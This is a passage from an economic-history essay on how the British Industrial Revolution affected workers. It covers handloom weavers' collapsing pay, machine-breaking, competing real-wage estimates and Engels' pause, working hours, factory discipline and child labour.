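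In the published version of the paper, Allen (2018) argues that these high earnings prompted the development of the power loom, which then ended them. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 improving it but never made it profitable. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful one in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and the women who worked it cost less than hand weavers. Another 1803 invention prepared the threads before they went on the loom, which let one woman and an assistant tend two looms.

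Allen calculates how fast a power loom had to run for a mill owner to earn a normal return of 10 to 15 per cent. At the cloth prices of 1800–14, it needed 36 to 38 shuttle crossings a minute, close to what Horrocks achieved. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64, a speed builders did not reach until around 1822. Allen concludes that without the weavers' golden age the power loom might never have been invented. He points to Ulster, where labour was cheap and weavers still made linen by hand in the 1840s. Power looms spread there only after the famine had reduced the population and wages had risen.

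This conclusion probably goes too far. On Allen's own figures, weavers earned about as much as labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s, when Cartwright was spending his fortune on the power loom and shortly before Horrocks started work in 1795. High pay may well have brought the loom into use sooner, but it can't be why inventors began developing it.

### The collapse in pay

In 1910 the statistician George Wood compiled the standard series for cotton workers' pay. It starts in 1806, after the best years. Pay is in old pence, 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound.

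| | 1806 | 1820 | 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly pay (pence) | 240 | 99 | 75 |
| As a share of 1806 | 100% | 41% | 31% |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Power looms in Britain | hardly any | 14,150 | about 100,000 (1833) |

Over the same years, pay in the cotton factories barely rose, from 121 pence in 1806 to 124 in 1820. A handloom weaver earned twice as much as a factory worker in 1806 and a fifth less in 1820.

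Writers quote very different percentages for the weavers' losses, mainly because they start from different years. In Wood's figures, the money wage fell by 59 per cent from 1806 to 1820 and by 69 per cent from 1806 to 1830. By some accounts, a weaver in the golden age before 1800 could make 40 shillings (480 pence) in a four-day week, and the fall from that level to 1820 is 79 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and estimate that by 1820 they were about a quarter of their level around 1800. A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured pay in food and reported that a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, a fall of 63 per cent. This measure is rough because it averages the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat that the money would buy, and cheap potatoes dominate the result.

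All these figures have weaknesses. Weavers' earnings varied with their speed, the kind of cloth and the district. Many of the later figures come from parliamentary inquiries prompted by weavers' petitions, and the petitioners had reason to exaggerate. But the Hammonds found the same decline in reports from people with no sympathy for the weavers. The fall in weekly pay may even understate the loss, because weavers worked longer hours as pay per piece fell. By the 1830s people commonly described them as working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

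It is less clear how much of the collapse the power loom caused. In 1820 a power loom wove about as fast as a good hand weaver, and a factory ran it perhaps a third longer each day. The 14,150 power looms in use could therefore do the work of roughly 20,000 handlooms, less than a tenth of the number in the trade. Yet about 85 per cent of the fall in money pay between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820. Weavers did much worse than other workers, which points to a cause within weaving, but at first the cause was probably too many weavers. Their number grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, and the end of the war in 1815 released soldiers who needed work.

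Even that cause was partly technological, because machine-made yarn had created the boom that drew people into weaving. The power loom mattered more after 1820. Engineers roughly doubled its effective speed between 1820 and 1842, and mills bought looms by the tens of thousands. With factory cloth so cheap, handloom weavers' pay had no prospect of recovering when trade did.

### Why weavers stayed

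Wood's figures show no fall in the number of handloom weavers until after 1831, a quarter of a century after their pay began to fall. One reason is that they had few other jobs to go to. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, or one for every 22 handloom weavers, and power-loom mills mostly hired women, whom they could pay less. Spinning mills employed about ten times as many people as factory weaving but were not growing fast enough to hire a large share of the handloom weavers. The historian Duncan Bythell, whom Acemoglu and Johnson follow on this point, found that people left handloom weaving slowly until factory work of all kinds expanded in the 1820s.

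The trade was also easy to enter. People could learn plain weaving quickly, a loom cost little, and the whole family could help at home. People with no better option therefore kept taking up weaving, which made it harder for other weavers to hold out for higher prices. Weavers who worked longer hours to make up for lower prices put still more cloth on the market. A skilled trade with a long apprenticeship might have shrunk as its pay fell, because fewer young people would have entered it.

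Another explanation is that weavers valued their independence. The historian David Landes wrote of "the obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give it up for better-paid factory work under discipline. A home weaver chose when to start and stop, and many took Monday off as well as Sunday. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this played a part but put more weight on the lack of jobs. The numbers support them for the years before 1820, when there was little factory work for weavers to refuse. Independence may have mattered more in the 1820s, when the mills were hiring, although they might not have hired a man of fifty.

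Building labourers in Lancashire earned about as much as weavers around 1770, but Allen finds that the labourers earned three to four times as much by the middle of the nineteenth century. A gap that wide suggests that many weavers could not move into building work, though wages alone can't show whether age, strength, distance or a lack of openings stopped them.

### Breaking the machines

Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and in 1780 a pamphleteer proposed taxing the machines, which may be the first call for a tax on automation. Workers did not object to every machine. In a complaint to a parliamentary committee, cotton spinners said that the jennies were in the hands of the poor, whereas rich men generally owned the larger patent machines, which needed a factory.

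The Luddites, who named themselves after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began by breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The stocking frame had been invented more than two hundred years earlier, but the knitters were angry that employers were using it to make shoddy goods cheaply with untrained labour. In 1812 the movement spread to Yorkshire, where cloth finishers attacked machines that did their job, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power-loom mills. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death that year, and the government sent in thousands of troops. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York for Luddite crimes, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

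Schneider and Vipond agree with the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari that machine-breakers mainly wanted to steer employers away from machines that made skill worthless and required factory discipline. They think the resistance eventually failed, though in some districts it may have delayed the adoption of machines and so contributed to the local industry's later decline.

Farm workers carried out the largest wave of unrest, the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, which involved more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Many of the rioters targeted threshing machines, which separate grain from the stalk and husk. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and farmers could run it with women and boys. Women in many of these villages had probably already lost spinning, the other work villagers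 relied on in winter.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in agricultural surveys, and matched both to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of the parishes where they found no machine and in 26.1 per cent of those where they found one. In 1834, winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in parishes with machines, while summer unemployment was no different.

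This comparison could mislead if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers mostly grew on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had about half as many machines for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. Using only the differences in the number of machines that soil explains, they estimate that one extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. The simple comparison, with other features of the parish held constant, gives about 0.4.

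The larger number overstates the effect of each machine because newspaper advertisements missed most of the machines in use. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one. If the same is true elsewhere, each machine in the data represents about nine real ones, and the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. The method also assumes that wheat soils affected unrest only through the machines. Wheat parishes may have differed in other ways, but they had been no more riotous than clay parishes before 1830, which makes the assumption more plausible.

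The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in the half of parishes farther from a manufacturing centre as in the closer half. Caprettini and Voth regard this result as suggestive, since the soil method does not work well on the smaller samples. They think labourers who lost winter work near a growing town could leave for a job there, while those farther away had few options besides protest.

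## Average pay between 1770 and 1850

Most British workers were neither hand spinners nor handloom weavers, and many never competed with a machine. Whether they gained depends on average real wages, which economic historians have disagreed about for a century. Published estimates of the rise between 1780 and 1840 range from 12 to 46.5 per cent, largely because historians have made different choices about prices and working days.

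### How historians build a real wage

Nobody in 1800 compiled national wage statistics. Historians start from the account books of estates, farms, builders and mills, which record what particular people received for a day or a week. They average these payments across occupations, giving more weight to the larger ones, and divide the result by a cost-of-living index, which follows the price of a fixed basket of goods. To get a year's income, they also need the number of days worked and the value of any food or lodging that came with the job:

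real annual income = (day's pay × days worked + value of food and lodging) ÷ cost of a year's basket

Account books mostly cover men with regular employers, so men's recorded wages can rise while a family's income falls because the wife has lost her spinning work.

The basket is a bigger source of disagreement. Allen's "respectability" basket includes 2,500 calories a day for an adult, plus linen, candles, lamp oil, fuel and an allowance for rent. Each item's share of spending matters a great deal in this period because food and cloth prices moved so differently. Suppose that money wages rise by 50 per cent, food prices rise by 60 per cent and cloth prices fall by 40 per cent. If food makes up 80 per cent of the basket and cloth 20 per cent, the cost of living rises by 40 per cent and the real wage by 7 per cent. If the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, the cost of living rises by 20 per cent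 and the real wage by 25 per cent.

Rent is hard to measure because few records survive. The economic historian Gregory Clark used the rents that charities charged on new leases. When prices are rising, as they were during the French wars, new tenants pay more than existing ones, so new leases overstate what the average family paid. An index that overstates rents in 1800 makes workers look poorer than they were that year and exaggerates their later gains.

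Most series also assume that people worked 250 days a year, which is a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, cite estimates of 165 days for some medieval workers and 330 days during the Industrial Revolution. If a labourer in 1800 worked 330 days, his yearly income was almost a third higher than the 250-day assumption implies.

### The pessimists' figures

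Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) built new indices of manual workers' earnings and living costs. Feinstein then adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants and the extra costs of living in towns, and concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared Feinstein's real wages with estimates of national output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen finds that the pause was most pronounced between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow.

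If the same price index applied to wages and output, the labour share would change in proportion to the real wage divided by output per worker. In Allen's figures, the real wage rose by 12 per cent and output per worker by 46 per cent, so the labour share would have fallen by about 23 per cent (1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77), for example from 60 per cent to 46 per cent.

That is a much larger fall than Allen's own series shows. In the data behind his paper, workers received 55.3 per cent of national income around 1780 and 49.0 per cent around 1840, a fall of 11 per cent. Crafts (2020) finds in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* that Allen's calculations actually divided Feinstein's money wages by a different cost-of-living index, which gives a rise in real wages of 18 per cent, and that Allen's method for output gives a rise of 39 per cent, not 46. On these corrected figures, the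 labour share fell by about 15 per cent (1.18 ÷ 1.39 = 0.85). The original pair of figures has had more influence. Carl Benedikt Frey quoted them in *The Technology Trap* (2019), which treats the period as a warning about modern automation.

The choice of years matters too, as the estimates for two overlapping periods show:

| Rise in average real wages | 1770–1833 | 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 8% or 13% | – |
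| Feinstein | 21% | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's prices | – | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | 40% | 46.5% |

Feinstein's series rises less over the later period partly because bread cost more in 1840 than in 1833. If wages had grown steadily between 1770 and 1833, a worker's pay would have risen over forty years by 5 per cent on the lowest estimate and 24 per cent on the highest. None of these estimates shows average pay falling, but even Clark's estimate of growth is well under half the 1.61 per cent a year that Allen reports for 1860 to 1900.

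The lowest estimates come from *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023), which studied England's counties separately. It found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Real wages rose sharply in the industrialising north and fell in the previously prosperous south, so a small average rise for the whole country combines a large gain in one region with a loss in the other. The south was also the centre of the Swing riots.

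### Allen's explanation: profits first, wages later

Allen explains the pause with a model in which Britain was short of capital. Inventions make each worker more productive, which has the same effect as adding workers. He estimates that this effect grew by 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1801 and by 1.3 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830. The effectively larger workforce needed more buildings, tools and houses. Extra labour could not easily make up for a shortage of these, because every new job in a town required housing and streets, and most trades had only one practical way of working. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, far below the value of 1 in a Cobb-Douglas economy.

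Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners could charge more for it. The rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, and profits made up a growing share of national income.

In the model, those profits eventually end the pause. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all saving came from property owners, who saved about 20 per cent of profits and 14 per cent of rents. If profits and rents each make up 20 per cent of national income, the country saves about 7 per cent of it. If profits rise to 40 per cent and rents fall to 12 per cent, it saves 9.5 per cent. These savings paid for more buildings and machines. By about 1850 the capital stock was growing as fast as the enlarged workforce, and from then on higher productivity raised wages.

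Allen concludes that wages could not have kept up with output earlier, because owners needed the higher profits to pay for the investment. This conclusion depends heavily on owners saving only 20 per cent of their profits. If they had saved more, the country could have invested as much while paying higher wages.

Allen chose the model's settings using the division of income in only two years, 1770 and 1860, and the model then reproduced the date when wages began to catch up. When he held productivity growth in the model at its pre-industrial rate, output per worker didn't grow and inequality didn't change. When he removed population growth, wages followed output closely and the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many additional workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so he doesn't think population growth alone caused the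 pause.

In this model, inventions delay workers' gains but don't make workers poorer than they would have been otherwise. But the low elasticity comes from Allen's estimate of how income shares changed between 1770 and 1860. If the labour share did not fall, there is much less reason to believe that a capital shortage held wages back.

### Clark's prices and Allen's reply

Clark argued that workers gained the most from the Industrial Revolution and that their real incomes rose much more than output per person. His wage figures use a new consumer price index. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen compared its components with those of Feinstein's index, accepted some of Clark's changes, rejected many others, and built a combined index from the parts he judged best. The combined index was much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's. This doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends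 on Allen's choices among another scholar's price series, but he later found a smaller pause in wage growth even with Clark's index.

Clark's larger claim also requires output to have grown slowly. He estimates that output per person rose by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73 per cent in Crafts's earlier estimates. He reaches this figure by arguing that people evaded more income tax in 1801 than earlier historians had assumed, which implies that Britain started out richer and grew less.

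Allen's reply on this point is stronger. He lists three contemporary estimates of national income from around 1800. Scaled to cover the whole of Britain, they come to £204 million, £241 million and £243 million, close to the standard modern figure of £232 million and well below Clark's. The slow growth that Clark estimates would also mean that all of the period's productivity gains came from textiles, but historians have found gains in iron, canals, shipping and farming too.

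### Workers hired by the year

Humphries and Weisdorf use the pay of men hired for a whole year, so they do not need to guess how many days people worked. They collected 6,800 such payments to unskilled men in England between 1260 and 1850. Many of these men also received food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the price of Allen's respectability basket. The resulting incomes rose over most of the period from about 1600, with a serious setback during the French wars. These incomes imply that the labour share fell below 60 per cent in early industrialisation and then recovered to about 65 per cent, which Humphries and Weisdorf describe as a more nuanced version of Engels' pause.

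They then apply the series to men hired by the day. If workers could switch between the two kinds of contract, a day labourer should have worked just enough days to match a yearly servant's income. Dividing yearly incomes by day wages gives a working year of well over 300 days during the Industrial Revolution. The higher incomes therefore came at least partly from working more days. If a man's working year grew from 250 to 300 days, for example, a 35 per cent rise in annual income would be a 12.5 per cent rise in income per day.

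The assumption that workers could switch freely between day labour and yearly service is doubtful for the early nineteenth century. Farm labourers in the threshing districts were short of winter work, and many would presumably have worked more days if farmers had hired them. Servants who ate at the farmer's table were also protected from high bread prices, while day labourers had to buy their bread. Humphries and Weisdorf tested their results by allowing day labourers to earn 5 per cent more than yearly servants after 1700, but they did not test what would happen if day labourers earned less. They estimate that only about one wage worker in six was a yearly servant by the 1850s.

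### The labour share and the product wage

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's or Humphries and Weisdorf's wages. He keeps Feinstein's money wages and Allen's living costs, but replaces the output figures with annual estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. Those estimates include a price index for everything Britain produced, so Crafts can calculate the product wage as well as the real wage. In this table, output and wages are set to 100 in 1770:

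| | Output per worker | Real wage | Product wage | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1780 | 104 | 105 | 97 | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 | 65.3% | 47.4% |

The labour share compares what employers pay with what their output sells for, so the product wage is the right measure for it. Between 1780 and 1840 the product wage rose by 44 per cent and output per worker by 38 per cent, which means that the labour share rose slightly. The real wage rose by only 21 per cent. The formula that links the three (labour share × output per worker × relative prices) separates the causes:

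- Allen's headline figures, with one price index: 0.77 × 1.46 × 1 = 1.12
- Crafts's figures: 1.04 × 1.38 × 0.84 = 1.21

On Crafts's figures, real wages lagged because the goods workers bought, mainly food, became more expensive relative to the goods they made. Much of the cheaper cotton cloth went abroad, and in 1840 Britain could buy 44 per cent fewer imports with the same quantity of exports than in 1801. Foreign customers therefore received much of the savings from the machines.

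Allen had partly anticipated this objection by also calculating the labour share in money terms, which requires no price index. The share still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. Relative prices can't explain that fall, so the dispute is also about the size of national income. Crafts's output data are newer and more detailed. In a 2019 study based on tables of incomes by social class, Allen himself put the labour share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846, which supports Crafts. Crafts's 2022 article kept the conclusion that the labour share changed little.

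The large fall in the labour share therefore probably did not happen, though these estimates are rough. Crafts's own series rises six percentage points between 1840 and 1850 and falls five in the next decade. He suggests that the term "Engels' pause" better fits the late eighteenth century, when the labour share dipped from 61 to about 56 per cent.

His figures still show little improvement in living standards. Average real pay rose by less than 5 per cent over the working life of someone who started in 1790 and stopped in 1830. Whether the rest of the gain went to mill owners or to customers overseas made little difference to that person's food and rent.

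### War, harvests, population and slow growth

Optimists often blame the stagnation on the French wars, poor harvests and grain tariffs, and ITIF adds the cost of the war debt. Parliament abolished the income tax in 1816, so the government paid much of the interest on the debt from taxes on goods workers bought, such as beer, tea and sugar.

Allen leaves these events out because his model reproduces the pause without them. They may therefore not have been necessary, but they could still have had an effect. The timing gives mixed evidence. Real wages rose by only about 4 per cent between 1810 and 1830, although the fighting stopped in 1815, so the war alone can't explain the stagnation. Real wages then rose by 17 per cent between 1840 and 1850, the decade in which Parliament repealed the grain tariffs, but railway building also increased the demand for labour in those years.

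Population growth is a better explanation for high food prices. In the 1803 edition of his *Essay on the Principle of Population*, Thomas Malthus argued that if manufacturing expands while the food supply stays the same, employers bid up wages, workers spend the extra money on food, and food prices rise until the workers are no better fed. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that English farm output per person fell by almost a quarter between 1780 and 1840. Imports made up some of the difference, but the tariffs made them more expensive.

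Crafts estimates how far this pressure would have lowered real wages before industrialisation. Annual population growth rose from 0.36 per cent between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 per cent between 1770 and 1820. The pre-industrial economy could absorb growth of a little under 0.5 per cent a year without a fall in real wages, so by 1820 Britain had about 35 per cent more people than that economy could have absorbed. In that economy, each additional 1 per cent of population had lowered wages by about 0.7 per cent. At that rate, real wages would have fallen by about 25 per cent, but they rose by 12 per cent.

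This is a strong argument that economic growth protected workers from something worse. It does not show how much of the protection came from machines, because better farming, coal and trade also contributed.

Crafts attributes flat wages mainly to slow productivity growth. He calculates growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour, capital and land. His estimates are 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.4 to 0.5 per cent from 1800 to 1830, and 0.6 to 0.8 per cent from 1830 to 1860. Allen had estimated 0.69 per cent for 1800 to 1830. Allen's higher figure makes flat wages look like a failure to share the gains, but Crafts's estimates imply that the gains were much smaller.

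The famous inventions had such a small effect because they reached few workers. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of the workforce. Steam power added only about 0.02 per cent a year to output per worker between 1800 and 1830, partly because early engines burned so much coal that few industries found them worth buying.

ITIF uses the same evidence to argue that people have misread the pause. Its productivity figures closely match Crafts's, and the study it cites on the labour share appears to be his article. ITIF's summary of that study mentions only the years after 1820, but the study covers 1770 to 1860 and so supports ITIF's argument better than the summary does. ITIF's argument is much weaker when it suggests that the link with Friedrich Engels is a reason for suspicion. Allen coined the name, and his evidence came from wage and output records,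 not from Engels's politics.

ITIF also claims that there was not enough new output "for either workers or owners to capture", but Crafts's figures contradict this for owners. Profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 28 per cent in 1840, while output per worker rose by 44 per cent. This means profits per worker rose to about 2.4 times their 1770 level, while the real wage rose by only 27 per cent. Most of the increase in the profit share came from landowners, whose share of national income fell from 22 to 12.5 per cent. Crafts calls this shift a redistribution from the old rich to the new rich. ITIF is right, however, that mill owners did not take a growing share from workers.

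### Prussia

British wages also depended on the country's wars, tariffs and harvests, so evidence from a second country helps to isolate the effect of industrialisation. Prussia, the largest German state, industrialised later, and its growth sped up in the 1850s. Becker and Hornung collected the wages of unskilled workers in 667 Prussian localities between 1800 and 1879 and extended the series to 1914 with county figures (*Industrialization and the Return to Labor*, 2025).

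Becker and Hornung compared how much wages changed near coal deposits with how much they changed farther away, a method called difference-in-differences. A tariff or bad harvest that affects all places equally does not affect the comparison. Coal was in the ground long before anyone built a steam engine, so its location is less likely than that of factories to reflect local wages or politics. Becker and Hornung also followed the wage gap over time to see when it opened.

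Wages in the coal regions rose above those in other regions once industrialisation accelerated in the 1850s, and the gap kept growing until the First World War. Unskilled workers near the new industry therefore got higher pay without the decades-long wait that Allen's account of Britain might suggest. This fits the finding that real wages rose in England's industrial north while the national average barely changed.

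The comparison measures only how one group of places did relative to another, so it can't show whether pay kept up with output. Some of the gap could even come from losses elsewhere, if factories near the coal took business from workshops in other districts. The timing also limits the parallel with Britain. British real wages were rising by the 1850s too, and Prussian employers could buy steam engines and railways that British engineers had spent decades improving. Prussia's coal regions may therefore have skipped the pause in wage growth that British workers went through.

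## Working hours, factory discipline and health

Real wage series show what a day's or a year's pay would buy, but not how long people worked for it, who controlled their working day, or how long they lived. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* gives the pessimists' usual argument that such small wage gains were unlikely to make up for longer hours, let alone damage to health.

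### Hours, from the testimony of witnesses

Few records of working hours survive from before the 1850s. In *The Longest Years*, Voth (2001) instead used witness statements from criminal trials, because witnesses usually told the court what time the crime happened and what they were doing. Voth collected statements that men gave around 1760, 1800 and 1830. Most come from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, and the rest from the travelling courts of northern England.

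The method copies a modern one, in which researchers give people a device that beeps at random moments and ask them to note what they are doing. If people are working at a third of the beeps, they work eight hours a day on average. In Voth's version the crimes replace the beeps. Crimes cluster at certain hours and on certain days, so he gave more weight to statements from times with few witnesses. He then multiplied the share of witnesses at work by the hours people spent awake. Around 1760, 41.5 per cent were at work. With about 17 waking hours a day, that gives:

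0.415 × 17 × 365 ≈ 2,580 hours a year

| Men's hours a year | All men | 95 per cent range | Farming | Manufacturing | Trade and services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1760 | 2,576 | 2,284–2,868 | 2,311 | 3,614 | 2,510 |
| 1800 | 3,328 | 3,060–3,596 | 3,431 | 3,028 | 3,365 |
| 1830 | 3,356 | 2,784–3,928 | 2,762 | 3,430 | 3,340 |

Annual working hours rose by 780, or 30 per cent, between 1760 and 1830, almost all of it before 1800. Voth gives 23 per cent as the most likely figure, but that seems to come from dividing the 780 hours by the 1830 total instead of the 1760 one. The 1830 total is equivalent to about 65 hours a week with no holidays, close to the 66 to 69 hours Schneider gives for spinning mills. The economic historian Mark Koyama, in Bet On It's *Koyama on Working Conditions During the Industrial Revolution*, treats 1830 as the peak and cites an estimate of 2,755 hours for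 1870.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Voth's 95 per cent range for the increase between 1760 and 1830 runs from 138 to 1,422 hours. Nine in ten of the witnesses were Londoners, and the 1830 sample contains only 28 men from the north. Traders made up 22.7 per cent of the London witnesses around 1830 but only 12.9 per cent of London's workers in the 1841 census. A shopkeeper who saw a theft at his own counter was already at work, so the method probably overstates hours in every period. Voth argues that this would affect the change over time only if the bias itself changed. Women's hours are a bigger problem for the estimate. Testimony by women at the Old Bailey suggests that their paid hours rose by only 3 to 10 per cent between the 1750s and about 1830, so an increase of 30 per cent is too high for the workforce as a whole.

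Machines don't seem to have caused most of the increase in working hours. Manufacturing hours were already long around 1760 and show no clear rise, while hours rose in farming, trade and services, which used little machinery. The figures for single sectors are rough, though, and those for farming are based on 19 to 35 men in each period. The historian Jan de Vries has argued that households chose to work more to buy new goods such as tea, sugar and printed cotton. If so, they presumably valued the goods more than the lost leisure. But many labourers may have worked longer because bread was expensive. The 1800 sample comes from years of war and bad harvests, but hours were just as long in 1830, so a temporary shortage can't fully explain the increase.

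Longer hours greatly reduce the gain in living standards. Consumption per person grew by 0.38 per cent a year between 1760 and 1831, or about 30 per cent in total. Men's hours grew at the same rate, so an hour of work bought roughly as much at the end as at the beginning. Voth valued each lost hour of leisure at what an hour's work could buy and subtracted the loss from the growth in consumption. That left growth of 0.04 to 0.05 per cent a year, or about 3 per cent over seventy years. If hours across the whole workforce rose by only 15 per cent, about half of the original gain would remain.

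Most wage series miss the increase in working hours because they are based on daily pay, which stays the same if a man works more days, or a longer day for the same money. Longer hours also make the machines look less productive, because ITIF's upper limit for growth in output per worker, 0.4 per cent a year, is about the same as Voth's estimate of the growth in men's hours.

Handloom weavers' hours changed far more than the average. Some reportedly earned 40 shillings in a four-day week before 1800, which comes to 10 pence an hour if they worked twelve hours a day. In 1830, 75 pence for six days of 14 to 16 hours came to less than a penny an hour. Both accounts need caution, because the four-day week describes the luckiest weavers in a boom, and the weavers who reported very long days wanted help from Parliament. People working at home also stopped to eat, mend the loom and fetch yarn. But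 even if the true hours in the 1830s were half of those reported, weavers earned less than 2 pence an hour.

### Factory discipline

E. P. Thompson thought the loss of control over work mattered at least as much as pay. The Daily Economy's *The Great Enrichment Was Enriching From the Start* quotes his view that industrialisation had a "truly catastrophic nature" and disputes it. But in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson accepted that average material standards improved slightly between 1790 and 1840. He argued that people experienced the improvement as a catastrophe because of the changes that came with it, so wage figures alone can't refute him.

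E. P. Thompson's 1967 essay "Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism" describes how people's working days changed. Farmers and craftsmen had mostly worked until a task was done, such as bringing in the hay or finishing the cloth. Men who controlled their own work often idled on Monday, a custom known as Saint Monday, and worked intensely at the end of the week. Mill owners paid for time instead of finished pieces, and their machines required everyone to start at the same time. They enforced this with bells, fines, locked gates and overseers. Thompson quotes a Dundee mill worker who remembered that managers put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry a watch. In his account, the first generation of factory workers learned the importance of time from their masters, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike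 for overtime pay.

The decline of Saint Monday fits this account only partly. Around 1760, men in London were much less likely to be at work on Mondays than on most other days. By 1800 the difference had disappeared, although the city had few factories. In Birmingham, according to research that Voth cites, the custom lasted into the second half of the nineteenth century. London women seem to have worked on Mondays even in the 1750s, so mostly men may have had the freedom Thompson described.

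Gregory Clark, who also argued that workers gained most from the Industrial Revolution, took the opposite view of discipline in a 1994 article, "Factory Discipline". Employers might impose strict rules to coordinate people whose tasks depended on one another, or to get more effort than workers would freely give. Clark concluded that discipline worked mainly by increasing effort, and that workers accepted it because they earned more. He argued that people working at home could in principle have worked as hard and earned more too, but lacked the self-control, so in effect they hired capitalists to make them work harder.

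Clark and Thompson agree that factories made people work more than they would have on their own. They disagree about whether workers chose this and whether the pay made up for it. In Clark's favour, mills usually paid more than the home work they replaced, and no law forced adults into them. Cafe Hayek's *The Great Enrichment Enriched From Its Start* (2023) quotes a historian who read working men's own writings and found that none of them missed the old days. The men preferred uncertain gains to a life of hard labour with no prospect of improvement. However, men who lived long enough and did well enough to write about their lives were not typical.

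Clark's argument is strongest for workers who had a good alternative. When a woman who had lost her hand-spinning work took a job at a frame, her choice showed only that the mill was better than little or no paid work, not that it was better than spinning at home had been in 1770. Many mill workers were children, whose parents or parish officers decided for them. Adults who left before their contracts ended could go to prison, because breach of contract by a worker was a criminal offence until 1875. Workers also couldn't choose a shorter day for less pay, since the machines ran the same hours for everyone. The high turnover in factories is harder to interpret. It suggests that many people tried factory work and disliked it, but also that many were able to leave.

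### Children at work

Children could not make the kind of choice Clark describes. Jane Humphries, in *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), studied more than 600 autobiographies by working men and noted when and why each had started work. The average starting age was over eleven for boys born before the 1790s, fell to about ten for those born in the first half of the nineteenth century, and rose again for those born after 1850. Boys tended to start earlier if their father had died, had left or could not earn enough.

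Humphries found that child labour spread both in the new mills and in older kinds of work such as farming, workshops and domestic service. Machines had made children more useful to employers by reducing the strength and skill that many tasks needed. But she also blames men's low and unreliable pay and the large number of children per adult in a fast-growing population. Competition from children held down adults' wages, which made parents more dependent on their children's earnings.

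In the 1851 census, about 2 per cent of boys aged five to nine had a recorded occupation, compared with about 37 per cent of boys and 20 per cent of girls aged ten to fourteen. The figure for the youngest boys is much lower than an average starting age of ten would suggest, since many boys must then have started at eight or nine. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions of work. An autobiographer might count a season of scaring birds as his first job, while a parent filling in a census form might leave it out, or might not count a child who helped at the family loom. The census also covered only one week in spring, and came after the first effective limits on child labour in textile mills.

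Almost all the autobiographers were men, so their books provide little evidence about girls, and the sample excludes anyone who died young or never learned to write. It probably makes childhood look better than it was, because the boys with the worst start were the least likely to write an autobiography. The change over time is more reliable than the exact age, provided that the kind of man who wrote an autobiography stayed the same. Child workers were entrants to the workforce who brought in extra family income but lost schooling and sometimes their health.

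### Life expectancy and the towns

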